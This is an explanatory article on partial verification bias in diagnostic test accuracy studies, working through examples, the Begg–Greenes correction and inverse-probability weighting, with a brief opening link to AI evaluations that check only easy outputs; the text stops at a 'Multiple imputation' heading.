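# Partial verification bias in diagnostic medicine as a precedent for verifying only easy AI outputs

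## What partial verification is and how it distorts measured accuracy

Partial verification bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a medical test. It arises when researchers establish the true condition of only some of the patients who took the test, selected non-randomly, and calculate accuracy from those patients alone. In the worked example below, the bias makes a test that misses one diseased patient in five appear to miss about one in forty.

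Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem as "work-up bias" in 1978, and Begg and Greenes called it "verification bias" in 1983 (Alonzo, 2014, *Verification Bias*). The 1983 paper also contained the first formal correction, according to Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Some medical writers call it "referral bias".

People who evaluate AI systems face a similar problem when they check only the outputs that are easy or inexpensive to check. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) note that if a model's stated confidence determines which of its answers a human reviews, estimating overall accuracy from those answers raises a verification-bias problem, citing Begg and Greenes.

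### The two-by-two table

A study of diagnostic accuracy compares two procedures. The index test is the one whose accuracy researchers want to measure, such as a scan, a blood marker or a question about where the patient feels pain. The reference standard, also called the gold standard, is the check that researchers take as the truth, such as a biopsy. Ideally every patient undergoes both, and the researchers count how often the two agree. A patient who has had the reference standard counts as verified.

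Alonzo's example is a hypothetical study of 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease. With everyone verified, the counts are:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Test negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the test does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Sensitivity and specificity each use the counts from a single column of the table.

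Each predictive value is calculated from one row of the table. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, 810 of 830, or 98%. More than half of the flagged patients are healthy, even though the test has 90% specificity, because there are nine healthy patients for every diseased one. The test flags a tenth of the healthy patients (90 people) and four-fifths of the diseased patients (80 people).

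The difference between columns and rows matters for everything that follows, because doctors tend to choose whom to verify by row.

### Why patients go unverified

Sometimes a negative result leaves nothing to examine. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans for distant spread of oesophageal cancer. A doctor can take tissue from a hotspot on the scan, but if the scan shows no hotspot, there is no site to sample.

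In other cases the reference standard is dangerous. Angiography is still considered the best method for finding a clot in the lungs, but it is invasive and carries serious risks. Doctors now regard it as unethical for patients at low risk, such as those with a low clinical probability of a clot and a negative blood test. The scoping review *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that patients can also refuse the test and equipment can be unavailable. Sometimes the reason is unknown, as in one prostate cancer study that de Groot and colleagues cite, where 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for ultrasound and biopsy but 54 of the 145 never had them.

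Cost produces the same pattern even when the reference standard isn't invasive. Hospitals use algorithms that search electronic health records for patients with a given condition, and the reference standard is a clinician who reads the whole chart. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) observe in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* that investigators often read the chart of every patient the algorithm flags but only some or none of the others. This is understandable on a small budget, since the flagged group may be small and the unflagged group very large. But every patient the algorithm missed is in the unflagged group, where investigators read a smaller share of the charts.

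Clinicians often use their judgement to choose which patients get the definitive test. For example, surgery settles whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous, but imaging, cell samples, symptoms, the patient's wishes and local practice all influence who has surgery, according to the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*.

A large majority of patients can go unverified. In the heart-scan data that Arifin and Yusof use for their tutorial, 2,688 patients had the scan, but only 471 had the coronary angiography that would confirm or refute its result. Patients who test positive can also be verified far more often than those who test negative. Alonzo reports a study of stress echocardiography, an ultrasound examination of the heart under exertion, in which 62.5% of patients who tested positive went on to angiography, compared with 6.9% of those who tested negative, a ratio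 of about nine to one.

### What happens to the thousand patients

Alonzo's hypothetical study has a ratio of ten to one, so it is not far-fetched. Suppose that doctors verify all 170 patients who test positive and a representative tenth of the 830 who test negative. The researchers now have this:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 80 | 90 | 0 | 170 |
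| Test negative | 2 | 81 | 747 | 830 |
| Total | 82 | 171 | 747 | 1,000 |

A researcher who drops the 747 unverified patients and calculates from the other 253 gets a naive, or complete-case, estimate. Sensitivity comes out at 80 of 82, or 98%, and specificity at 81 of 171, or 47%. The estimated prevalence is 82 of 253, or 32%, more than three times the true figure.

The table now omits 18 of the 20 diseased patients whom the test missed, so the test seems to miss almost no one. It also omits 729 of the 810 healthy patients whom the test correctly cleared. The 90 false alarms are therefore compared with 81 correct all-clears instead of 810, which makes false alarms seem much more common among healthy patients than they are. Both distortions arise even though nobody misread a scan or a biopsy.

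The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Write Se and Sp for the true sensitivity and specificity, v₁ for the share of positives whom doctors verify and v₀ for the share of negatives. If verification depends on the test result and nothing else, then on average

naive sensitivity = Se·v₁ / (Se·v₁ + (1 − Se)·v₀)

naive specificity = Sp·v₀ / (Sp·v₀ + (1 − Sp)·v₁)

The distortion is easier to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The naive odds for sensitivity are the true odds multiplied by v₁/v₀, and the naive odds for specificity are the true odds divided by the same ratio. In the example the ratio is 10, so a true sensitivity of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes 40 to 1, or 98%. A true specificity of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes 0.9 to 1, or 47%.

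Only the ratio of the two verification rates matters, so verifying half of the positives and a twentieth of the negatives would give the same wrong estimates on average. The prevalence of the disease does not affect the bias. If doctors verified negatives more often than positives, both errors would change direction.

Poor tests also gain the most in apparent sensitivity. If doctors verify positives at ten times the rate of negatives, a test that catches only 20% of diseased patients would seem to catch 71%. A coin toss, with sensitivity and specificity of 50% each, would have a naive sensitivity of 91% and a naive specificity of 9%. If doctors verify only positives, any test has a naive sensitivity of 100% and a naive specificity of zero.

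*Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a study of appendicitis in children. Its reference standard was microscopic examination of the removed appendix, so it could include only children who had had the operation. In that study, pain in the lower right abdomen had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 5%. Nearly all children who have their appendix removed have that pain, whether or not they turn out to have appendicitis, and many children without the pain never had surgery and so were left out of the study.

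A milder case in the same chapter concerns jaundice in newborns, which spreads down the body from the head as bilirubin, a yellow pigment, builds up in the blood. Moyer and colleagues asked doctors and nurses to judge by eye how far down the jaundice reached, and compared their answers with a blood test. Jaundice below the nipple line had a sensitivity of 97% for a high bilirubin level but a specificity of only 19%. However, the study included only babies who were already due to have the blood test, and staff ordered that test partly because of how yellow the baby looked, so babies with little or no jaundice were almost certainly underrepresented. This selection raises the measured sensitivity and lowers the measured specificity, but the two figures don't show by how much.

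Naive figures do more damage when someone applies them in another setting. If a doctor applies the 98% and 47% from Alonzo's example in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, as in the full study, Bayes' rule gives a positive predictive value of 17%, when the correct value is 47%. The doctor would then trust a positive result far too little and a negative result too much, expecting about one missed patient in every 176 people with a negative result, when there is about one in 42.

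Partial verification also distorts the measured accuracy of tests that return a score instead of a yes or no, but less predictably. These tests are usually judged by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a diseased patient scores higher than a healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Alonzo notes that a naive analysis can overstate both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate at every cut-off, which makes the AUC too low. The naive AUC can also be too high under other patterns of verification, depending on how accurate the test is.

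### What survives when only the test result drives checking

The predictive values in Alonzo's example do not change. Among verified positives, 80 of 170 have the disease, as before. Among verified negatives, 81 of 83 are healthy, which is again 98%. The doctors chose patients by test result, so they verified only a tenth of the negatives, but that tenth had the same mix of sick and healthy patients as the whole row. Each predictive value is calculated from a single row of the table, so verifying fewer patients in that row doesn't bias it. Sensitivity and specificity are biased because they combine cells from both rows, which were sampled at different rates.

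The UCSF chapter notes that the reverse happens in a more familiar design, the case-control study. Researchers in such a study recruit diseased and healthy people separately, in numbers they choose. Sensitivity and specificity remain valid, but the predictive values depend on those numbers.

The diagnostic odds ratio is also unaffected. *The diagnostic odds ratio* (Glas, Lijmer and colleagues, 2003) defines it as the odds of a positive result among the diseased divided by the odds of a positive result among the healthy. A value of 1 means that the test does not discriminate, and higher values mean better discrimination. In the full table it is (80 × 810) / (90 × 20) = 36. In the verified part it is (80 × 81) / (90 × 2), which is also 36. The verification rate for positives multiplies both 80 and 90, and the rate for negatives multiplies both 810 and 20, so each rate appears once in the numerator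 and once in the denominator and cancels. The paper also shows that the ratio can be written using the two predictive values alone, so if those are right, the odds ratio is too.

| Measure | Everyone verified | Verified patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 98% |
| Specificity | 90% | 47% |
| Prevalence | 10% | 32% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 89% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 47% |
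| Negative predictive value | 98% | 98% |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 36 | 36 |

(It is a coincidence of these numbers that the naive specificity and the positive predictive value are both 47%.)

Knottnerus (1987), in *The Effects of Disease Verification and Referral on the Relationship Between Symptoms and Diseases*, described the same pattern in general practice, with symptoms in place of a test. If symptoms influence which patients a doctor investigates, and the patients' still unknown disease status has no direct influence, the doctor will observe a sensitivity that is too high and a specificity that is too low, but the predictive values and the odds ratio will not change.

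Partial verification leaves the odds ratio intact, but this is less useful than it may sound. Glas and colleagues warn that two tests with the same odds ratio can have very different sensitivity and specificity. In Alonzo's example, a sensitivity of 80% with a specificity of 90% gives an odds ratio of 36, and so does a sensitivity of 98% with a specificity of 47%. The ratio indicates that the test discriminates, but a hospital cannot use it to work out how many sick patients it will send home.

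Because the predictive values survive partial verification, researchers can correct for the missing data. If they know they verified one negative in ten, they can multiply the test-negative row by ten to estimate the original table, which is the idea behind the Begg–Greenes correction. However, the correction can be unreliable when the verified sample contains few diseased patients. In Alonzo's example, all the information about missed patients comes from two people. About 12% of random samples of 83 negatives would contain no diseased patients, and the correction would then estimate that the test missed no one.

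### When other information drives checking as well

The predictive values stay accurate only if doctors use the test result alone to decide who gets the reference standard, and doctors rarely do. De Groot and colleagues say that when other patient information influences that decision, the predictive values are biased too.

The jaundice example shows why. Some babies have antibodies from their mother that destroy their red blood cells and raise their bilirubin, and a laboratory test called the Coombs test detects these antibodies. A doctor may order the bilirubin test for a baby who hardly looks yellow because the Coombs test was positive. The barely yellow babies who get the bilirubin test are then at higher risk than barely yellow babies in general. The UCSF chapter concludes that the negative predictive value will probably come out too low in such cases.

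Alonzo's numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that doctors again verify 83 of the 830 negatives, but pick the patients who worry them, and so find 10 of the 20 missed patients instead of 2. The negative predictive value among the verified falls from 98% to 88% (73 of 83), and the odds ratio falls from 36 to about 6.5. Naive sensitivity becomes 89% (80 of 90), which is nearer to the true 80% than before. The doctors' good judgment partly corrects the error in sensitivity but introduces errors in the predictive value and odds ratio, and a researcher who sees only the verified patients cannot detect either effect.

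The direction of the bias is harder to predict for positive results. A doctor may skip the reference standard because something else in the chart suggests a false positive. The verified positives are then more likely to have the disease than positives overall, and the measured positive predictive value is too high. A doctor may also skip it because the diagnosis already seems certain, which makes the measured value too low. Both can happen in one study, and the UCSF chapter says they may cancel out.

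### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians treat partial verification as a missing-data problem, because every patient has an index test result but the true disease status is missing for unverified patients. Their options depend on why it is missing.

When verification is unrelated to the test result, the disease or anything else about the patient, the data are "missing completely at random". The verified patients are then a representative sample of everyone tested, so the naive estimate is unbiased.

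Under "missing at random", whether a case is verified depends only on recorded information and, given that information, not on the truth. Suppose the staff of a newborn ward decide whether to order a bilirubin test from how far the jaundice reaches and the Coombs result, both of which are in the study's data. Among babies with the same extent of jaundice and the same Coombs result, tested and untested babies do not differ systematically, so the tested can stand in for the untested. The term is a poor one, since choosing babies by their jaundice is not random in the ordinary sense. The recorded data contain what a correction needs, but naive estimates can still be far off. Alonzo's 1,000 patients are missing at random, and their naive specificity is off by 43 percentage points.

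When data are "missing not at random", which Alonzo calls nonignorable, whether a patient is verified depends on the patient's true disease status or on unrecorded facts related to it. Arifin and Yusof give the example of clinicians who withhold the reference standard because they have already determined the patient's disease status themselves. A cardiologist might be sure from a patient's manner and colour that the arteries are clear, and send the patient home without ordering angiography or recording why. Among patients with the same scan result and the same file, those who had angiography then have a different chance of disease from those who did not, and the size of the difference cannot be worked out from the file.

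Whether data are missing at random depends as much on what was recorded as on the doctor's decisions. If staff in the newborn study had not recorded the Coombs results, the same decisions about the same babies would have produced data missing not at random. Researchers cannot test the missing-at-random assumption with the data they have because, as de Groot and colleagues note, it concerns information that nobody observed.

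## The Begg–Greenes correction

When selection for the reference standard depends only on the test result, partial verification does not bias the predictive values, and Begg and Greenes used them to recover sensitivity and specificity. The correction needs only six counts and simple arithmetic. A researcher takes the share of diseased patients among the verified positives and among the verified negatives, applies each share to everyone with that test result, and calculates sensitivity and specificity from the completed table.

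### Derivation

Write T = 1 for a positive index test and T = 0 for a negative one, D = 1 for a diseased patient and D = 0 for a healthy one, and V = 1 for a verified patient. Sensitivity is P(T = 1 | D = 1), the probability of a positive test given disease. By the definition of conditional probability,

Se = P(T = 1 and D = 1) / P(D = 1)

Nobody can calculate this directly, because both parts of the fraction involve the disease status of unverified patients. Bayes' rule rewrites it in terms of the test result. The chance that a patient is both positive and diseased is the chance of a positive test times the chance that a positive patient has the disease. Since every diseased patient tested either positive or negative, P(D = 1) is the sum of two such products. Write t for the chance of a positive test, q₁ for the chance that a positive patient has the disease and q₀ for the chance that a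 negative patient does. Then

Se = t·q₁ / [t·q₁ + (1 − t)·q₀]

So far this is algebra, and it holds for any test and any pattern of checking. Everyone took the index test, so researchers can estimate t from the whole sample. The other two, q₁ and q₀, are harder, because they cover unverified patients too. The missing-at-random assumption enters here, in a single line:

P(D = 1 | T) = P(D = 1 | T, V = 1)

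The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, the disease is as common in the verified patients as in the whole group. If that is false, the calculation will still run but give a wrong answer.

Now put in counts. Let s₁ and r₁ be the numbers of diseased and healthy patients among the verified positives, s₀ and r₀ the same for the verified negatives, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of all patients who tested positive and negative. The share of diseased patients is p₁ = s₁/(s₁ + r₁) among verified positives and p₀ = s₀/(s₀ + r₀) among verified negatives. These shares estimate q₁ and q₀, and n₁/(n₁ + n₀) estimates t, so

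Se = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Sp = n₀(1 − p₀) / [n₀(1 − p₀) + n₁(1 − p₁)]

Alonzo notes that these are also the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed counts most probable. Weighting each verified patient by the inverse of the verification rate for their test result gives the same two estimates.

### The stress echocardiography study

The formulas amount to adding the unverified patients to the two-by-two table one row at a time. De Groot and colleagues describe the result as an inflated table, showing the counts as if everyone had received the reference standard.

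Iglesias-Garriz and colleagues published the study of stress echocardiography in 2005. They followed 487 consecutive patients who came to a hospital emergency room with chest pain that no injury explained. All 487 had the heart ultrasound, but only 78 had the angiography that would show whether they had significant coronary artery disease. Alonzo gives the counts:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Unverified | Total |
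|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 43 | 7 | 30 | 80 |
| Test negative | 15 | 13 | 379 | 407 |

The naive sensitivity is 43 of 58, or 74.1%, and the naive specificity is 13 of 20, or 65.0%.

To correct them, start with the positives. Angiography found disease in 43 of 50, or 86%, so the correction assigns disease to 86% of the 30 unverified positives, which is 25.8 people. Among the verified negatives 15 of 28 had the disease, or 53.6%, and the same share of the 379 unverified negatives is 203 people. (Fractions of patients are harmless here, since these are expected numbers.) The completed table is:

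| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 68.8 | 11.2 | 80 |
| Test negative | 218.0 | 189.0 | 407 |
| Total | 286.8 | 200.2 | 487 |

The corrected sensitivity is 68.8 of 286.8, or 24.0%, and the corrected specificity is 189.0 of 200.2, or 94.4%. A doctor who relied on the naive figures would think the test catches three in four diseased patients, when the corrected figure is about one in four.

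The odds formula from the previous section gives a quick check. Doctors verified positives at 9.08 times the rate of negatives. The naive odds for sensitivity are 43 to 15, or 2.87. Dividing by 9.08 gives corrected odds of 0.316, or a sensitivity of 24.0%.

The 24% implies that 218 of the 407 people with a negative test had significant coronary disease, but the correction extrapolates 203 of those cases from the angiography results of just 28 other people. If doctors sent patients with negative scans to angiography mainly when something else worried them, those 28 were sicker than the remaining 379, and the corrected sensitivity is too low. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a drug-induced version of this test in which referral depended on the patient's history as well as on test results. If one in ten of the 379 had the disease, instead of more than half, sensitivity would be about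 57%, which is well below the naive 74% but also far above 24%.

### How precise the corrected figures are

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected sensitivity can be very imprecise, and the variance formula shows why. It is easiest to follow in odds. The formula for sensitivity implies that

Se / (1 − Se) = (n₁ / n₀) × (p₁ / p₀)

Chance affects how many patients test positive, how many verified positives have the disease and how many verified negatives do. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, and the three variances add. With n for the total number of patients,

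variance of the log odds = n/(n₁n₀) + (1 − p₁)/s₁ + (1 − p₀)/s₀

Multiplying this by [Se(1 − Se)]² gives the approximate variance of the sensitivity itself.

When few of the verified negatives have the disease, 1 − p₀ is close to 1 and the last term is close to 1/s₀. The precision of the estimate then depends mostly on s₀, the number of diseased patients the researchers found among the verified negatives. Testing thousands more people without verifying them reduces only the first term.

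In the stress echocardiography data, the three terms are 0.015, 0.003 and 0.031, so the 28 verified negatives account for 63% of the variance. The standard 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 16% to 32%. If the shares of diseased patients had stayed the same, 30 more angiograms on the 30 unverified positives would have narrowed the interval from 7.9 percentage points either side to 7.8. The same number on unverified negatives would have narrowed it to 6.5.

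Specificity has a formula of the same form, with p₁/r₁ and p₀/r₀ as the last two terms, and the verified positives can matter more in it. In this study, the largest term comes from the seven healthy patients among the verified positives. The interval for specificity is 90% to 99%.

The heart-scan data in Arifin and Yusof's tutorial are more lopsided. Doctors verified 427 positive scans and found coronary disease in 195 of those patients, but they verified only 44 negative scans and found disease in 5. The correction lowers sensitivity from 97.5% to 81.9% and raises specificity from 14.4% to 59.2%. Although the study tested 2,688 people, nearly all the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from the five patients found to have disease after a negative scan.

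The same arithmetic applies when the "test" is software. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) presents a free calculator for researchers who check a record-searching algorithm by reading charts. In its invented example, the algorithm flags 100 of 1,100 patients, and reviewers read 50 charts from the flagged group and 50 from the rest. They find one false alarm and three missed patients. Naive sensitivity is 94.2%, but corrected sensitivity is 62.0%, because three missed patients in 50 charts scale up to 60 among the 1,000 unflagged patients.

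The published 95% interval for that 62.0% is 55% to 68%, which is far too narrow for an estimate that depends on three people. The Begg–Greenes variance formula gives 36% to 88%. (The paper also gives the corrected prevalence as 9.1%, which is the share of patients the algorithm flagged. Its own completed table implies 14.4%.)

Here are the four examples side by side, with intervals from the variance formula:

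| Data | Diseased among verified negatives | Corrected sensitivity | 95% interval | Share of variance from verified negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress echocardiography | 15 of 28 | 24% | 16% to 32% | 63% |
| Arifin and Yusof's heart scans | 5 of 44 | 82% | 69% to 94% | 98% |
| Bhasin and colleagues' algorithm | 3 of 50 | 62% | 36% to 88% | 96% |
| Alonzo's 1,000 patients | 2 of 83 | 80% | 58% to 102% | 97% |

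A sensitivity of 102% is impossible, but the standard interval can include it because it is symmetric around the estimate. That symmetry is a poor approximation when the estimate is near 100% or the counts are small. Harel and Zhou (2005), in *Multiple Imputation for Correcting Verification Bias*, warn that intervals of this type can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. One alternative they describe is to calculate the interval for the log odds and convert its ends back to probabilities, which can never go above 100%. For Alonzo's patients, that gives 50% to 94%, which is more sensible than the standard interval but hardly more informative.

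### Adding other recorded information

The correction can also take account of reasons for checking other than the index test, if someone recorded them. The assumption becomes P(D = 1 | T, X) = P(D = 1 | T, X, V = 1), where X stands for the other recorded facts, or covariates. In the newborn ward of the previous section, a researcher would divide the babies by extent of jaundice and Coombs result, fill in the untested babies within each group, and add the groups up. If n₁ₓ and p₁ₓ are the number of positives and the share of diseased patients in group x, and n₀ₓ and p₀ₓ the same for negatives, then

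Se = Σ n₁ₓp₁ₓ / Σ (n₁ₓp₁ₓ + n₀ₓp₀ₓ)

with the sums running over all the groups.

This version can change the predictive values too. When Arifin and Yusof adjust the heart-scan data for whether the patient is 60 or older, the positive predictive value falls from 45.7% to 44.4%, the negative predictive value rises from 88.6% to 90.5%, and sensitivity rises from 81.9% to 84.0%. These changes are small relative to the uncertainty in the estimates, but age is only one of the factors a cardiologist might consider. De Groot and colleagues caution that extending the method beyond a single test result requires exact knowledge of the reasons for the partial verification and its patterns.

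Each added yes-or-no covariate doubles the number of groups. The heart-scan data have three: sex, age group, and whether exercise or a drug put the heart under stress. Together they make eight groups for each test result. Only five of the verified negatives had disease, so at least three of the eight negative groups have no verified diseased patient, and the correction counts every unverified negative in those groups as healthy. One diseased patient in a group with few verified patients can stand for many others. If a group contains unverified patients but no verified ones, the diseased share of its verified patients is zero divided by zero, and the correction's sum is undefined. Ten yes-or-no covariates would make 1,024 groups for each test result, more than twice the number of patients who had angiography.

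Logistic regression is the usual way round this. The researcher fits an equation to the verified patients that predicts the probability of disease from the test result and covariates, then uses it to calculate a probability p̂ᵢ for every patient i, verified or not. With Tᵢ as that patient's test result,

Se = Σ Tᵢp̂ᵢ / Σ p̂ᵢ

Sp = Σ (1 − Tᵢ)(1 − p̂ᵢ) / Σ (1 − p̂ᵢ)

Arifin and Yusof credit this extension to Alonzo and Pepe, and the free R package *PVBcorrect* implements it. The extension can handle covariates such as exact age or a blood level without cutting them into bands. The variance formula becomes complicated, so researchers usually bootstrap instead. They draw many random samples from their existing patients, repeat the calculation on each, and see how much the answers vary.

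A regression that includes every possible interaction between the test result and the covariates gives the same estimates as the groups do and has the same problem with empty cells. Regression helps only if the researcher leaves some interactions out, for example by assuming that being over 60 multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor whether the scan was positive or negative. Estimates for poorly verified groups can then draw on data from well-verified ones, but the assumption may be wrong, and it is hardest to check in the poorly verified groups. As a compromise, He and McDermott (2012), in *A robust method using propensity score stratification for correcting verification bias*, estimate each patient's probability of verification, separately for positives and negatives, and group patients by that probability instead of by every combination of covariates. In their simulations, the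 estimates were more robust than those from existing methods when the regression equations were wrong.

### No verified negatives, or none with the disease

If nobody verifies any test-negative patients, s₀ and r₀ are both zero, so p₀ is zero divided by zero. The correction then gives no value for sensitivity or specificity, however much data there is on test-positive patients.

This nearly happened in a prostate screening study. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA). The study's doctors advised a biopsy if any of the three was positive, so verification depended on all three results, and the correction needed eight groups, one for each combination. The 221 men with three negative results were not meant to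 have a biopsy, but one did because separate software had marked a lesion on his MRI scan. The correction therefore uses his biopsy result alone to estimate how many of the other 220 had cancer.

His biopsy showed no significant cancer, so the correction assigned no cancer to any of the 220 men. The specificity of MRI rose from 50.7% to 78.9%, while its sensitivity barely changed, from 87.5% to 87.9%. Day and colleagues say they expected little change in sensitivity because the men came from the general population, but a simpler reason is that the correction added no cancers among these 220 men. If that one biopsy had found cancer, the correction would have assigned cancer to all 220, and the sensitivity of MRI would have been about 7%. Bootstrapping cannot reveal this dependence on one biopsy, because every resample either includes the same man with the same result or leaves him out, in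 which case the formula has no value. Day and colleagues recommend that studies verify a random sample of people who test negative on everything.

The correction also gives a sensitivity of exactly 100% whenever the verified negatives include no diseased patients, because p₀ is then zero and so is the second term in the denominator. The variance formula fails in the same case because it divides by s₀, which is also zero.

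In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) examine a 2004 study in which Dannecker and colleagues tested self-collected swabs for human papillomavirus, as a sign of cervical cancer. Of 435 women, 122 had colposcopy, the reference standard. Dannecker and colleagues reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, with no confidence interval. Cronin and Vickers point out that they had found no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

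Researchers in that position can still calculate an upper limit on the number of missed patients. Suppose the 83 verified negatives in Alonzo's example had all been healthy. The corrected sensitivity would be 100%, but at the 95% confidence level, up to 3.5% of all negatives could have the disease. That would mean 29 missed patients among the 830 negatives and a sensitivity of 73%.

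## Inverse-probability weighting, imputation and doubly robust estimates

The Begg–Greenes correction fills in the disease status of unverified patients. Inverse-probability weighting leaves those patients out and gives more weight to verified patients whom doctors were less likely to verify.

Inverse-probability weighting comes from survey sampling, where Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952. Suppose a survey reaches one in two villagers and one in ten city dwellers. To estimate how many people in the country are unemployed, a statistician counts each unemployed villager in the sample as two people and each unemployed city dweller as ten. The weight is one divided by the chance of selection, and on average the weighted count equals the true total.

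In a diagnostic study, the chance of selection is the probability of verification, written π. Doctors in the stress echocardiography study verified 50 of 80 positives and 28 of 407 negatives, so each verified positive has a weight of 80/50 = 1.6 and each verified negative has a weight of 407/28, or about 14.5.

| Verified patients | Diseased | Healthy | Weight | Weighted diseased | Weighted healthy |
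|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 43 | 7 | 1.6 | 68.8 | 11.2 |
| Test negative | 15 | 13 | 14.5 | 218.0 | 189.0 |

The weighted counts match the completed Begg–Greenes table, so sensitivity is again 24.0% and specificity 94.4%. The arithmetic is the same in a different order, since Begg–Greenes multiplies the 80 positives by 43/50 and weighting multiplies the 43 patients by 80/50. The two methods give the same estimates whenever they use the same patient groups and a separate rate for each group. The estimates can differ when a researcher replaces the groups with a regression equation.

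### Estimating the verification probability

Researchers who verify a random tenth of the negatives know π, because they chose it. When doctors decide, researchers have to estimate it. Alonzo and Pepe (2005), in *Assessing accuracy of a continuous screening test*, adapted the Horvitz–Thompson weights to this problem, and the usual way to estimate π is a logistic regression of verification on the test result T and other recorded facts X:

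π = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β₀ + β₁T + β₂X)])

With the test result as the only predictor, the stress echocardiography data give β₀ = −2.61 and β₁ = 3.12, which translate back into 6.9% for negatives and 62.5% for positives. With more predictors, each patient i gets an individual estimate π̂ᵢ, and

Se = Σ TᵢVᵢDᵢ/π̂ᵢ / Σ VᵢDᵢ/π̂ᵢ

Sp = Σ (1 − Tᵢ)Vᵢ(1 − Dᵢ)/π̂ᵢ / Σ Vᵢ(1 − Dᵢ)/π̂ᵢ

Since Vᵢ is 0 for an unverified patient, the unknown disease status never enters the sums.

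A practical advantage of weighting is that researchers can fit the verification equation to all 487 patients, because they know who had the reference standard. They can fit a disease equation only to the 78 who had angiography. But weighting is very sensitive to errors in low verification probabilities. Estimating a true probability of 60% as 61% hardly changes the weight, while estimating 1% as 2% halves it, from 100 to 50.

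Very small verification probabilities make the weighted estimate unstable even when researchers have estimated those probabilities exactly. Suppose that 200 of the 830 test-negative patients in Alonzo's example are young people without symptoms, that one of them has the disease, and that doctors verify each of them with a probability of 1 in 200. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the researchers know everyone else's disease status. If doctors verify one person from this group and that person is healthy, the weighted sensitivity is 80 of 99, or 81%. If that person has the disease, the weighting counts 200 missed patients, and sensitivity falls to 80 of 299, or 27%. The weighted count of diseased patients is right on average, because a 1-in-200 chance of adding 200 patients averages out at one. But a single study will report something near 81% or 27%, and the researchers won't know how far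 that is from the true value of 80%. Analysts sometimes cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but undercounts the patients whom doctors rarely verify.

A verification probability of zero is worse, because the weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. The calculation may still run without an error message, because it sums only over verified patients. A group that doctors never verify drops out of those sums, so the estimate describes only the remaining patients. Logistic regression can hide this problem, because its equation never produces a probability of exactly zero. It extrapolates from other patients and assigns such a group a small positive probability.

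Weighting requires every kind of patient in the study to have some chance of verification, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* uses the term "extreme verification bias" for studies of two tests in which no patient who tests negative on both gets the reference standard, and concludes that the true and false positive fractions cannot then be estimated. Day and colleagues narrowly avoided this problem in their prostate study, where only one man with three negative results had a biopsy, and he would get a weight of 221.

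### Tests that return a score

The same weights work for a test that returns a score. A researcher picks a cut-off c, treats scores of c or more as positive, and calculates

TPR(c) = Σ I(Tᵢ ≥ c)VᵢDᵢ/π̂ᵢ / Σ VᵢDᵢ/π̂ᵢ

FPR(c) = Σ I(Tᵢ ≥ c)Vᵢ(1 − Dᵢ)/π̂ᵢ / Σ Vᵢ(1 − Dᵢ)/π̂ᵢ

where I(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if not. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the sensitivity at that cut-off, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is one minus the specificity. Repeating this for every cut-off and plotting TPR against FPR gives the corrected receiver operating characteristic curve.

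Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients and only three possible scores:

| Score | Diseased | Healthy | Share verified | Verified diseased | Verified healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60 | 40 |
| Middle | 30 | 160 | 50% | 15 | 80 |
| Low | 10 | 700 | 10% | 1 | 70 |

If only a high score counts as positive, the TPR is 60% and the FPR is 4% in the full data, compared with 79% and 21% among verified patients. The AUC is 0.89 in the full data and 0.82 among verified patients. Weighting the verified patients by 1, 2 and 10 restores the original counts and therefore the original ROC curve.

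A researcher can also calculate the corrected AUC directly by pairing every verified diseased patient i with every verified healthy patient j and giving each pair a weight of 1/(π̂ᵢπ̂ⱼ). The AUC is the weighted share of pairs in which the diseased patient scores higher, with ties counting as half. The weights multiply, so a pair of low scorers in the example counts a hundred times as much as a pair of high scorers. The one verified diseased patient with a low score appears in all 70 low-scoring pairs.

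Alonzo and Pepe applied their methods to data from hearing tests in newborns. Besides weighting, they proposed two corrections based on an equation that predicts each patient's probability of disease. One is the regression form of Begg–Greenes. The other, mean score imputation, keeps the known status of verified patients and uses the predicted probabilities only for the rest.

### Multiple imputation

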